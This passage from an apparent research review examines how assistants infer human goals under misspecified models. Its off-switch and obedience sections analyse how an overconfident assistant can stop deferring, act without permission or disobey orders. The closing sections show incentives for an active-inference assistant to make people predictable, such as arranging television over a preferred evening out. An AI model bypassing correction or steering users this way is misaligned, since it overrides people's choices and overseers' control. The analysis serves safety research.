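Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing*, showed people animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks come to the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and a building hides one from the student. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers tend to conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and hoped to find it around the corner, although the Mexican truck never appears.

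The model that best matched the viewers' ratings treated the student as Boltzmann-rational and as planning from beliefs instead of from the facts. It did better than a version in which the student knew where every truck was, a version in which walking took no effort, and a set of simple cues from the student's movements. An observer that assumes full knowledge can't explain why the student looked around the corner, just as it couldn't explain the detour to the notice board.

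In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2021), Alanqary, Lin and colleagues asked people to judge the goals of agents that sometimes made mistakes while collecting gems from behind locked doors or stacking blocks. An agent that uses its only key on the wrong door may still want the gem it can no longer reach, but an observer that assumes good planning would rule out that gem as its goal. The model that best matched people's judgements assumes that agents plan only a limited way ahead, sometimes confuse similar goals and sometimes slip when they act, which supports the resource-rational family of models.

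In *Seeing and Understanding Epistemic Actions*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) asked whether people can recognise when someone is acting to learn something. They filmed volunteers shaking a closed box to find out either how many objects were inside or what shape the objects were. Other people then watched the films without sound cues to the answer and could tell what each volunteer was trying to learn. Observers therefore see information as a goal, and any good model of an observer has to allow for this. The result doesn't show whether observers think people value information for itself or only for its use, a point on which active inference and standard decision theory differ.

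None of the three studies tested an active-inference observer. The useless notice board would make a suitable test. If viewers expect someone with no use for the news to prefer the path past the board, they are judging more like an active-inference observer than a Boltzmann-rational one.

A model that matches human judgements can still be wrong about goals. The student in the food-truck experiment is animated and has no desires, so the experiment measures only how viewers attribute them. The people shaking boxes had real goals, so the researchers could mark each viewer's answer right or wrong.

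### Hunting a stag with a computer

In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) studied people who had to work out a partner's strategy while playing a version of the stag hunt. In this game, a player can catch a rabbit alone but needs a partner to catch a stag, which is worth more. Six people each played 40 rounds in a grid maze with a computer partner, and the researchers converted their points into money.

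A player started each round with 15 points and lost one per turn. A rabbit added 10 points for the player who caught it, and a stag added 20 for both. Someone who caught a rabbit on the fifth turn would finish with 20 points, and two players who caught the stag on the eighth would finish with 27 each. But if the partner took a rabbit on the eighth turn instead, the person waiting by the stag would be left with 7. In this example, hunting the stag gives a higher expected score only if the partner is more than 65 percent likely to cooperate.

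The computer alternated between a competitive strategy, in which it mostly went for rabbits, and a cooperative one, in which it chased the stag even when a rabbit was close. It didn't try to infer what the person was doing under either strategy. Yoshida and colleagues inferred this afterwards, using a model that ranks strategies by depth of reasoning. A first-order player ignores the partner's goals. A second-order player assumes that the partner is first-order, a third-order player assumes that the partner is second-order, and so on. Players at every depth choose moves by the Boltzmann rule.

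The study compared eight models in which people kept to one depth of reasoning with eight in which people estimated the computer's depth from its moves and played one level above it. The second group explained people's choices better, and its best model allowed for partners of up to the fifth order. In the paper's example, the person's estimated depth rose and fell with the computer's strategy.

This is good evidence that the players adapted to their partner, but weaker evidence of exactly how deep their strategies were. The researchers pooled the data from all six people. They also classed the computer's cooperative strategy as fifth-order, so nobody needed a strategy above the sixth order. In a simpler simulated version of the game, strategies of the fourth order and above were almost identical, and identifying a partner's depth took about 60 moves because the first steps towards the stag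 were also steps towards the rabbit.

Yoshida and colleagues also prove that a player who doesn't think about the partner can behave exactly like a sophisticated one if its utility function gives weight to the partner's payoff. Stag hunting alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a player is using theory of mind or is concerned for others. Changing the computer partner's strategy helps, because someone with fixed prosocial preferences has no reason to switch strategies in response.

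Two later studies compared parts of the model with measurements other than the players' choices. In *Neural Mechanisms of Belief Inference during Cooperative Games*, Yoshida, Seymour and colleagues used brain imaging and found that activity in one region of the prefrontal cortex tracked how uncertain a player should be about the partner's strategy, while activity in another tracked the depth of the player's own strategy. *Computational and dynamic models in neuroimaging* notes that the players didn't know their partner was a computer. In *Cooperation and heterogeneity of the autistic mind*, Yoshida, Dziobek and colleagues (2010) had autistic people play the game. A reduced ability to plan repeated steps was associated with lower general intelligence, while a different measure predicted the severity of symptoms.

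Friston co-wrote all three studies, but the model doesn't use expected free energy or a bonus for gaining information. It also takes the value of stags and rabbits as given, so it estimates how people reason but not what they want.

People may not need to infer a partner's goal to coordinate. *Computational joint action* (De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues, 2024) modelled pairs of people whose hands were mechanically linked. Each person had to pass through their own point on the way to a shared target, while pulling on the other as little as possible. In the model, each person only predicts the partner's next movement from earlier ones, then chooses an action by a Boltzmann rule. The model reproduced how the pairs' performance changed over repeated attempts.

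### Robots that cook with people

In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a kitchen robot has to infer a person's goal while the person is still cooking. The robot hears a vague request, such as "something healthy", and watches what the person does. A language model proposes dishes that fit both and scores how useful each possible next step would be for making them. The robot then compares sequences of a few steps and takes the first step of the best one.

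The robot can also ask a question. It does so when its uncertainty about the dish, measured as entropy, exceeds a threshold set by a penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls. Suppose two dishes are possible and the penalty is at half of its scale, which gives a threshold of 0.35 nats. The robot asks if the dishes are equally likely (0.69 nats), but not if one has a probability of 90 percent (0.33 nats). Without active inference, this rule produces the clarifying questions that Da Costa and colleagues expect from a curious agent. But it ignores the consequences of a wrong guess, so the robot is as likely to ask about the colour of a sauce as about an ingredient that would make the person ill.

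Most of the evidence comes from 967 simulated sessions, in which a simulated person cooked one of 30 recipes and the robot didn't have the list of recipes.

| What the robot used | Unnecessary steps per meal | Share of the time its best guess was right |
|---|---|---|
| Stated wishes only, with a small language model | 13.1 | 56% |
| The person's actions only | 11.8 | 50% |
| An earlier method based on dialogue | 13.4 | 57% |
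| Wishes and actions | 4.9 | 58% |
| Wishes, actions and about two questions per meal | 4.1 | 75% |

Combining wishes with actions hardly improved the robot's best guess, but it removed more than half of the wasted steps. The robot planned ahead and chose steps that suited several likely dishes, so it could help without knowing which one was right. Asking questions did improve the guess. With a larger language model, the last row improves to 3.1 unnecessary steps and 79 percent correct guesses. Ghose and colleagues also report that the last wrong guess then came in the first 7 percent of the session. That would make the robot right at least 93 percent of the time, so they probably counted correct guesses differently for the two figures.

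The trials with people were much smaller. Three members of the research group who hadn't worked on the project each cooked one meal with a real robot, using mock ingredients and saying aloud what they were doing. One asked for "something quick" and started a smoothie, and the robot began blending before all the ingredients were there. Another made a salad. The robot asked whether to use the pan or the bowl, and after hearing "the bowl" it made one mistake, with the oil. It took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step. These trials show that the system runs, but three meals are too few to estimate how often it would misread people.

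In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot gets a person to reveal their goal without using language. It steers them towards "critical decision points", where people with different goals would act differently. For instance, salad and stew share many ingredients, so fetching a tomato reveals little. The robot fetches all the shared ingredients itself, which leaves the person only actions that reveal their goal, such as putting the kale in the bowl or in the pan.

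In simulation, a meal took 18.7 steps on average with none wasted. This robot added 0.7 steps. A robot that passively updated its beliefs and helped with the most likely dish added 11.0. A third robot, which sought the largest change in its beliefs and also got a reward for steps that suited the most likely dish, added 7.0. This combination of goals resembles expected free energy. The third robot often committed too early, for example by fetching an onion that the dish didn't need. This is a reason to be cautious about adding an information bonus to a single best guess, though an active-inference agent that averaged over all the dishes might do better.

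The simulated people followed the same recipe structures that the researchers used to train the robot's goal predictor, so the observer model was guaranteed to be correct. In the two meals with a real robot, one of the researchers played the human. The new method wasted one step in one meal and three in the other, while the competing methods wasted seven to ten.

The same method works against a person. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot shows itself to make the hider flee towards a critical point, then moves out of sight and watches where the hider goes next. In real trials, a researcher drove the hider, following one of six preset strategies. The robot caught it in 27 steps on average, compared with about 66 for a robot that explored at random and about 51 for one that gave chase. The robot can thus learn a person's goal faster by influencing what the person does, whether it is helping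 or opposing them.

### Active inference with live partners

No published study seems to have had an active-inference agent infer a live person's preferences and act on them, as Da Costa and colleagues propose. The nearest is *Towards Self-Supervised Intent Recognition in Human-Robot Collaboration using Active Inference* (Warnakulasuriya, Plosila and Haghbayan, 2026), in which a robot arm infers a person's intention from their position, their hand movements and how their voice commands fade. The fading stands in for changing trust. The model treats the intention as a hidden state that can change during the task.

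In simulations, the robot succeeded 86 percent of the time with an uncertain model and 79 percent when its observations were also noisy. With a real arm in an object-handover task, its accuracy fell to about 68 percent. The drop reflects noise and ambiguous timing that the simulations and the model left out. How good 68 percent is depends on the number of possible intentions, since guessing between two would give 50 percent.

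An intention to take an object is much less than a preference as the proposal uses the term. The robot has no separate model of the person's beliefs, so it couldn't tell someone who doesn't want the object from someone who hasn't noticed it.

The largest study with live people, *Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026), used expected free energy to choose what 200 participants would do next in two online experiments. In one, the program estimated each person's ability by picking the most informative test questions, and it needed 30 to 40 percent fewer questions than a fixed test. In the other, it looked for the most effective treatment and identified it up to three times as accurately as a fixed design.

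This shows that the calculations can run fast enough to respond to people in real time. But the program inferred abilities and treatment effects, not preferences, which the researchers supplied. The ability test had no preferred outcomes, so the score reduces to information gain, which researchers have long used to design experiments. Gautheron and colleagues also acknowledge that planning one step at a time, as they did, is generally worse than planning ahead.

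Research on hearing aids comes closer to the proposal's purpose. *Reactive Environments for Active Inference Agents with RxEnvironments.jl* (2024) describes an agent on the user's phone that suggests hearing aid settings and adjusts its next suggestions to the user's reactions. According to *A Probabilistic Generative Model for Spectral Speech Enhancement* (2026), a reaction might be a gesture or a button press meaning "like" or "dislike", and the agent can't directly observe the user's true preferences. That paper covers the sound processing and leaves the model of the user for later. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) proposes similar agents for computer interfaces in general and illustrates them with imagined cases.

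In *Active Inference Modeling of Socially Shared Cognition in Virtual Reality* (2026), 14 students sorted ambiguous objects, such as a camping stove, into kitchen and garage items, first with a scripted partner that got every one wrong and then with one another. An active-inference model predicted their recorded choices but didn't act on its predictions. The predictions became more accurate as the session went on, and were more accurate still when the model included how closely partners' eye movements matched. In *A Hybrid Human-Neurorobotics Approach to Primary Intersubjectivity via Active Inference*, a person guided a robot's arm by hand in an experiment on how person and robot influence each other. The person's movement counted for 90 percent of the arm's position.

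### When the partner is a real person

A simulated partner usually keeps the goal its programmer gives it. Real people may drop a goal because of what the robot does, and only an experiment with people can show how often. In *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2023), 22 people worked alongside three robots, including a "proactive" one that predicted how people would respond to its own moves. The participants performed best with the "naive" robot, then with the proactive one, and worst with the "reactive" one. Yet they felt that they had changed their goals around the naive robot and not around the other two.

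A developer who looked only at performance would choose the naive robot. Changing goals may have mattered little to these people, since little depended on which one they pursued. When people care about their goals, a robot could score well on the same measure by getting in their way until they settled for something else.

People also have expectations about the robot. Before the experiment in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), ten participants said they generally trusted a robot with simple tasks but were significantly less willing to work with one. The study attributes this mainly to doubts about whether the robot could read their intentions. People with such doubts might exaggerate their movements to be understood, which an observer model fitted to people acting alone wouldn't predict.

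Most of these experiments need a known goal to score the observer against, so researchers usually assign one. In *Proactive Robot Control for Collaborative Manipulation Using Human Intent* (2023), ten people each carried a tray with a robot 24 times, each time to one of three places. The researchers told each person where to go and how committed to be to that place. The person and the robot didn't know each other's goals and could communicate only through the forces on the tray. Assigning goals makes misattributions easy to count, but here the instructions also set the strength of each person's preference, which is among the hardest things to infer from behaviour.

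Assigned goals also remove most of the difficulties described in earlier sections. Participants know what they are supposed to want, and they have learned and practised the task, so they are unlikely to hold the kind of false belief that makes someone avoid a café they love. A 20-minute session is also too short for their tastes to change. The observer usually has a short list of possible goals that includes the right one. Identifying one of three equally likely goals takes 1.6 bits of information, and identifying one of 30 equally likely recipes takes 4.9. But even 20 independent yes-or-no preferences can be combined in about a million ways, and a robot that has learned which dish someone is making has learned almost nothing about their other preferences.

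## Tests of goal inference with a wrong model of the person

In daily life, the goals an assistant considers may not include the person's actual goal. Its observer model is then misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses is true.

The notice-board observer that assumes full knowledge has only two hypotheses, "wants coffee and knows which café is open" and "likes the board". Both are false, because the person wants coffee but doesn't know which café is open. Each detour is about 55 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, so two detours raise the observer's probability for "likes the board" from 10 percent to 99.7 percent.

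### More data and more confidence

The person skips the detour on 12 percent of mornings, and each skip divides the odds of the wrong goal by 55. But detours are far more common than skips, so those odds still grow about 21-fold per morning on average.

Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian's beliefs end up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, even if all of them are false. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this set as the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true process. The person's real behaviour is 0.13 nats from "likes the board" and 3.18 nats from "wants coffee and knows", so the observer settles on the wrong goal, "likes the board", because it predicts the walks better. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*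 that more data reduces the influence of a bad prior but generally doesn't fix a wrong model.

Berk also showed that beliefs may never settle. Suppose that going to the wrong café first adds four steps instead of six. The detour then saves as much walking as it adds, so the person takes it half the time, and the two hypotheses predict equally badly. After 100 mornings, there is a 92 percent chance that the observer is more than 99 percent sure of one of them, with either equally likely. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect. It also cites a result by Grünwald and Langford in which a learner with infinitely many hypotheses believes bad ones forever, though which one keeps changing.

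A wrong model of the person also makes the ranges that Bayesian observers report unreliable. A 95 percent range for how much someone likes coffee should contain the right value about 95 percent of the time. When the model is misspecified, the actual rate can be arbitrarily far from the stated one, according to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020).

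People also learn, which is another source of error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for handling human biases assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. Suppose the person makes the detour on 20 mornings, then works out the cafés' schedule and stops. Each skipped detour cancels the evidence from one earlier detour, so after 19 mornings without one the observer is still 86 percent sure that the person likes the board.

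*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners whose actions affect the data they see. Their beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that best fit the data those actions produce. For example, if an assistant is sure the person likes the board and so plans every walk past it, the assistant no longer sees which mornings the person would have skipped it.

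Approximate inference can make an observer even more confident. To keep the calculation manageable, active-inference programs often treat some unknowns as independent of each other. A person who skips a café may love it and expect it to be closed, or only mildly like it and expect it to be open. After two months of recorded choices, these two explanations are equally probable, and the other two combinations of liking and expectation are almost ruled out. An observer that treats liking and expectation as independent can't represent this. If it gives each liking and each expectation a probability of one half, the two combinations that are almost ruled out get half of the total probability, and its variational free energy becomes very high. It gets a lower free energy by becoming almost certain of one explanation, which depends on where the calculation starts.

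The same thing happens with continuous quantities. If two unknowns have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of −0.95, the best approximation that treats them as independent gives each a standard deviation only 31 percent of its true value. A program can avoid this by modelling the two together, but the calculation takes longer.

### Small errors in the human model

The notice-board observer is badly wrong about what the person knows. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of the person leads to a nearly correct inferred reward.

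They first proved that it needn't. When actions are continuous, one can take any recording of behaviour and construct a person who differs from the observer's model by as little as one likes, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The constructed person deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the recording and nowhere else. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and derive a more hopeful result for what they call log-concave behaviour:

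E( squared error in the reward ) ≤ (2/c) × KL( true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour )

Here c measures how sharply action probabilities respond to the reward. Roughly, log-concavity means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes it more attractive. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity does not hold.

They also bound the right-hand side for particular biases, but the bounds are loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an error of only 0.01 in the person's beliefs about the effects of actions allows a divergence of up to 8 nats. At the notice board, the divergence is 3.18 nats, so the theorem guarantees little there.

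Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future, and the error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the error in the human model. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as the researchers changed its model of the player from near-perfect play to an imitation of these people.

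This is evidence that better human models help, at least when the improvement leads straight to the correct model. Someone improving a model of a real person doesn't know which changes lead there. The game's reward was also a single number, and the players had no false beliefs about where the pad was.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people to compare observers that knew a person's bias with observers that treated the person as Boltzmann-rational. The biases included short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Treating a biased person as merely noisy, as the Boltzmann model does, was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. The observer in the notice-board example also does worse than its prior, because its probability for "wants coffee" falls from 0.9 to 0.003 after two detours.

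An observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational. In two cases, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none.

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the observer models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward was, so the observer learned only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 nats. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged, so the observer learned 0.70 nats.

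### Errors that do no harm

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which errors an observer can make and still learn a reward that ranks all plans correctly. An observer that assumes people are Boltzmann-rational can be wrong about their precision, since this only rescales the reward, but about nothing else. If the reward only has to make the right plans optimal, this observer can also misjudge people in other ways, as long as the best action is still the most probable one in every situation. The coffee drinker doesn't meet even this weaker condition, because the observer treats going straight to the open café as best and the person usually does something else. An observer that assumes people always choose optimally tolerates no errors.

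In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, where it ranks all plans the same way as the true reward, to 1. They proved that any mistake about the discount factor or the effects of actions, however small, can cause an error of about 0.5, which they consider very large.

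The cause is the function h from the roadworks example, which can alter a reward without changing the behaviour that the reward predicts. The alteration includes the discount factor δ times the value of h in the next situation. If h is 1,000 at the café and 0 elsewhere, the alteration is harmless as long as δ is right. But if the observer uses 0.91 and the person's discount factor is 0.90, each step into the café seems to be worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units more than it is.

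An observer that prefers small rewards would avoid such an extreme h. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of these cases, if the true reward is still among them. Their result is about guarantees, so it is compatible with the small errors in the experiments by Hong and colleagues. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is usually false. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two rewards, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank plans in opposite orders.

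*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the reward an observer learns works about as well in new environments as the person does, provided that a reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every environment. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about their task, but not the coffee drinker, whose detours the observer can explain only with a completely different goal.

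Berk's result applies to active-inference observers because they update by Bayes' rule or approximate it. Errors about what a person believes are dangerous for them too, as with the driver models that left their lane and didn't return. But they don't tolerate errors in precision as the Boltzmann-rational observer does, because their precision also multiplies the information gain. Suppose a person has a precision of 2 and the observer assumes 1. To reproduce the person's choices, the observer has to double the preferences and add a liking for informative options. At the board, it infers 0.69 nats of liking that the person doesn't have. If it assumes a precision of 4, it infers 0.35 nats of dislike instead. Wei and colleagues, for instance, fixed the precision at 1 in their driver models.

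Neither Hong and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues tested an active-inference observer. They found that more accurate models of people lead to more accurate inferred rewards, which may well hold for such an observer too. But their experiments don't show how quickly its errors would shrink, or whether its behaviour model is log-concave.

### Asking the person

Da Costa and colleagues expect their agent to be curious about people and to ask when it is unsure. At the notice board, the agent could ask which of its two hypotheses is true. The table shows how much information the agent would expect to gain from an honest and accurate answer.

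| Detours seen | Probability of "likes the board" | Expected information from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent | 0.33 nats |
| 1 | 86 percent | 0.41 nats |
| 2 | 99.7 percent | 0.02 nats |
| 3 | 99.99 percent | 0.0006 nats |

If the agent assigns a penalty of 0.1 nats to an interruption, it will ask before the first detour or just after it. By the second detour, it is too confident to ask. The kitchen robot of Ghose and colleagues has the same weakness because it asks only when its uncertainty is high enough.

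A late question might not help anyway. Suppose the agent asks after two detours, the person says that they don't care about the board, and the agent thinks people answer such questions correctly 95 percent of the time. The answer divides the agent's odds that the person likes the board by 19, but the agent is still 95 percent sure that they do.

Even an agent that fully trusts the answer only moves to its other false hypothesis. It now has the right goal but still thinks the person knows which café is open, so it doesn't tell them. Asking "Do you know which café is open?" would help, but the agent has no reason to ask because in its model everybody knows, so the expected information is zero. The curiosity that Da Costa and colleagues describe is a safeguard when the agent is unsure between hypotheses and one of them is right, but it doesn't help with possibilities that the agent has left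 out.

### Waiting for permission

An agent could also propose an action and let the person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse when a robot would want to do this. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure how good its plan is. If U is the plan's value to the person, being off is worth 0, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows the plan, then the benefit of waiting is

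Δ = E( π(U) × U ) − max( E(U), 0 )

Δ is never negative when the person always decides correctly, because the person stops exactly the plans that would do harm. If the person sometimes errs, the robot has to weigh their mistakes against its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

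Suppose an assistant plans to take someone to an alternative to the café, which is 0.5 better for a person who mildly likes the café and 7 worse for one who loves it. The person knows that the café is open but, when asked for permission, gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. If the assistant puts the chance that the person loves the café at 5 percent, waiting for an answer is worth 0.31 more than going ahead, so it waits. If it puts the chance at 0.3 percent, waiting is 0.005 worse, so it goes ahead without permission. Only the assistant's confidence has changed. If that confidence comes from a wrong model, the assistant stops deferring when it most needs correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their analysis to any distribution of beliefs and human errors,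 and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

Waiting also fails when the person lacks a fact. Someone who loves the café but wrongly thinks it is closed will agree to go elsewhere. The assistant would then take their consent as evidence that its plan was good.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives many orders, infers the person's preferences from them and decides each time whether to obey. With a correct model, the ideal robot never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and it does better if the person makes mistakes. But in simulations, robots whose models left out features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and some did worse than they would have by always obeying.

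One of their examples shows how this can happen. A robot models a person's preferences as a weighted sum of two features. It can choose an action that scores 1, 0 or −1 on both features. Whatever the weights are, one of the extreme actions is at least as good as the middle one. Suppose the features are the temperatures of two rooms and the middle action is to leave the heating alone. Apart from ties, no preferences the robot can represent make "leave it alone" the best order, so the robot never follows it. It can't learn that the person is comfortable, because comfort isn't among its features.

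### Wider hypotheses, fit checks and defaults

The most direct remedy is to consider more hypotheses. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than robots with exactly the right features, and still eventually did better than robots that obeyed blindly. Chan and colleagues also found that assuming roughly the right type of bias is often enough, which supports this approach.

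In the notice board example, the observer can find the truth if it starts by giving just 1 percent probability, taken from the other coffee hypothesis, to "wants coffee and doesn't know which café is open". After one detour, this probability rises to 7 percent, and asking whether the person knows which café is open is worth 0.26 nats. An agent that interrupts only when a question is worth more than 0.1 nats would now ask. Even without asking, it would find the truth eventually because the person sometimes skips the detour. On average, the true hypothesis becomes as probable as "likes the board" after about 18 mornings and reaches 95 percent after about 40.

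The designer, or the agent's own search for better models, still has to supply the missing hypothesis. The structure learning that Da Costa and colleagues propose could in principle do this. A wider set of hypotheses also makes it more likely that several fit equally well, leaving the agent unsure. This uncertainty is usually safer than false certainty, but it makes the agent less useful.

Jewson reviews a method that makes observers less confident without adding hypotheses. It raises the probability of the data to a power w below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With w = 1/4, each detour multiplies the odds of "likes the board" by 2.7 instead of 55, and two detours raise its probability only to 45 percent. But four detours raise it to 86 percent, so the agent still reaches the wrong answer, though it has more time to ask first.

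Agents that depart further from Bayes' rule can sometimes avoid that answer. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) studies an agent that underreacts to new information and can settle near a mixture of hypotheses that predicts better than any one of them. In one application, the agent finds the correct causal model where a Bayesian agent fails. But in the notice-board example, the best mixture gives about 90 percent of the weight to "likes the board" and 10 percent to "wants coffee and knows". This mixture predicts the frequency of detours perfectly but is mostly wrong about the person's goal.

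An observer can also check whether its best hypothesis fits the data at all. The reliability gate in the empathy simulations can't do this, since it measures only how concentrated the agent's beliefs are. In 30 mornings, the coffee drinker skips the detour between three and four times on average. "Likes the board" gives four or more skips a probability of only 0.2 percent, so an observer that ran this check would have good reason to distrust its model, even if the other hypothesis fit worse. But a person who chose more precisely and never skipped the detour would fit the wrong hypothesis perfectly. To catch that case, the observer could repeat the inference with several observer models and see whether the conclusion changes, which Jewson calls sensitivity analysis. Here the probability of "likes the board" after one detour would range from 10 to 86 percent, so the conclusion clearly depends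 on the model.

Milli and colleagues designed a robot that checks whether its model of a person's preferences fits their orders, and obeys by default if it doesn't. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless. For each one, it estimates which preferences best explain that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed on that basis. A robot with the right features would almost always have obeyed, so if this one often wouldn't have, it infers that features are missing and keeps obeying. In simulations, it did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The check relies on a property of maximum-likelihood estimates, which use no prior, so an active-inference agent would need a different test.

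Designers could also make an agent less certain than its evidence warrants, so that it defers more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the agent less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown separately from ordinary preferences. In its version of the game, the robot can also block or cause its own shutdown. The shutdown command should work as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task, so that a robot could be wrong about a person's ordinary preferences and still stop when told to.

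Obedience leaves the person worse off when they, rather than the assistant, are mistaken, as when someone who loves the café thinks it is closed and orders the assistant to take them elsewhere. The assistant can avoid most of this loss by telling them the café is open before it obeys.

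## Formal analyses of the incentive to make people predictable

An assistant that knows exactly what a person wants can still serve them badly if it can improve its score without providing what they want. Da Costa and colleagues describe an agent that scores its plans by surprise and uncertainty, both of which can fall when a person becomes easier to predict. The agent might therefore steer people into situations that are easy to read, make their lives more routine, or change what they expect and want, even if this leaves them no better off.

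### Situations that are easy to read

An agent can lower its expected free energy by choosing situations with less ambiguity. Suppose an assistant plans a person's evenings and learns how they went from the messages the person sends afterwards. After an evening out, the message is equally likely to be short or chatty. After an evening of television, it is short 95 percent of the time. The ambiguity is 0.69 nats for the evening out and 0.20 for television. Replacing the evening out with television therefore lowers ambiguity by 0.49 nats, which outweighs any smaller loss in preference satisfaction.

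Suppose the assistant has correctly inferred that the person's preferences give evenings out a weight of 0.6 and television a weight of 0.4. The assistant can arrange either kind of evening or leave the choice to the person, who would go out 60 percent of the time.

| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange an evening out | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Arrange an evening of television | 0.92 | 0.20 | 1.11 |
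| Leave the choice to the person | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the assistant has to arrange the evening itself, it picks television, even though the person would rather go out. It would keep picking television until the preference for going out reached 62 percent. Extra sensors make this worse. With five independent signals, each as noisy as the messages, the difference in ambiguity grows to 2.47 nats, and the assistant would pick television unless the person preferred going out by about 12 to 1. The fitted driver models that avoided noisy observations as if drivers disliked them had the same fault.

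But the best plan in the table leaves the choice to the person. Its risk is zero because the predicted mix of evenings matches the preferred mix. Wei calls this distribution matching and points out that it leads an agent to seek diverse outcomes. Minimizing risk therefore doesn't favor a monotonous life unless the preferences are narrow. Ambiguity shifts the best mix towards television without eliminating evenings out. If the assistant could set the mix exactly, its score would be lowest with evenings out 48 percent of the time, or 11 percent with five signals.

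Minimising risk can even favour plans with unknown consequences. In their grid world, Torresan and colleagues found that agents without intermediate goals sometimes assigned low risk to plans that failed, because the agents had rarely tried those plans. When a preference is sharply peaked, a flat prediction is closer to it than a prediction with its peak in the wrong place. In the evening example, an untried suggestion that the assistant thinks equally likely to lead to either kind of evening has a risk of 0.02 nats, compared with 0.92 for one certain to lead to television.

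The incentive also depends on whether the assistant's preferences are over states or observations. The table uses preferences over states, as the formal First Law does. If the preferences were over messages instead, and the assistant favored neither short nor chatty ones, both kinds of evening would score 0.69. Television would still lower ambiguity by 0.49 nats, but it would raise risk by the same amount, because a 95/5 split is further from an even one. Wei shows that, in general, information gain equals the total uncertainty about the next observation minus ambiguity. Making a person's signals more alike lowers both, so it doesn't by itself yield information.

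Information gain draws the agent towards people and situations it doesn't yet understand, which works against the incentive to simplify them. This protection weakens with time, because an assistant that has worked for the same person for years has little left to learn about them. Knowing the person's state doesn't remove the noise in their messages, so an assistant with preferences over states would have as much reason as ever to arrange television, and less curiosity to counteract it.

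### Routine and changed tastes

Measuring well-being as log evidence creates a more direct incentive to make people predictable. Suppose a person has four kinds of evening and expects each with a probability of 25 percent. Every evening then scores −1.39 nats. If the person instead expects television with a probability of 95 percent, an evening of television scores −0.05 nats. The second life scores much higher on nearly every evening, even if the person finds it dull.

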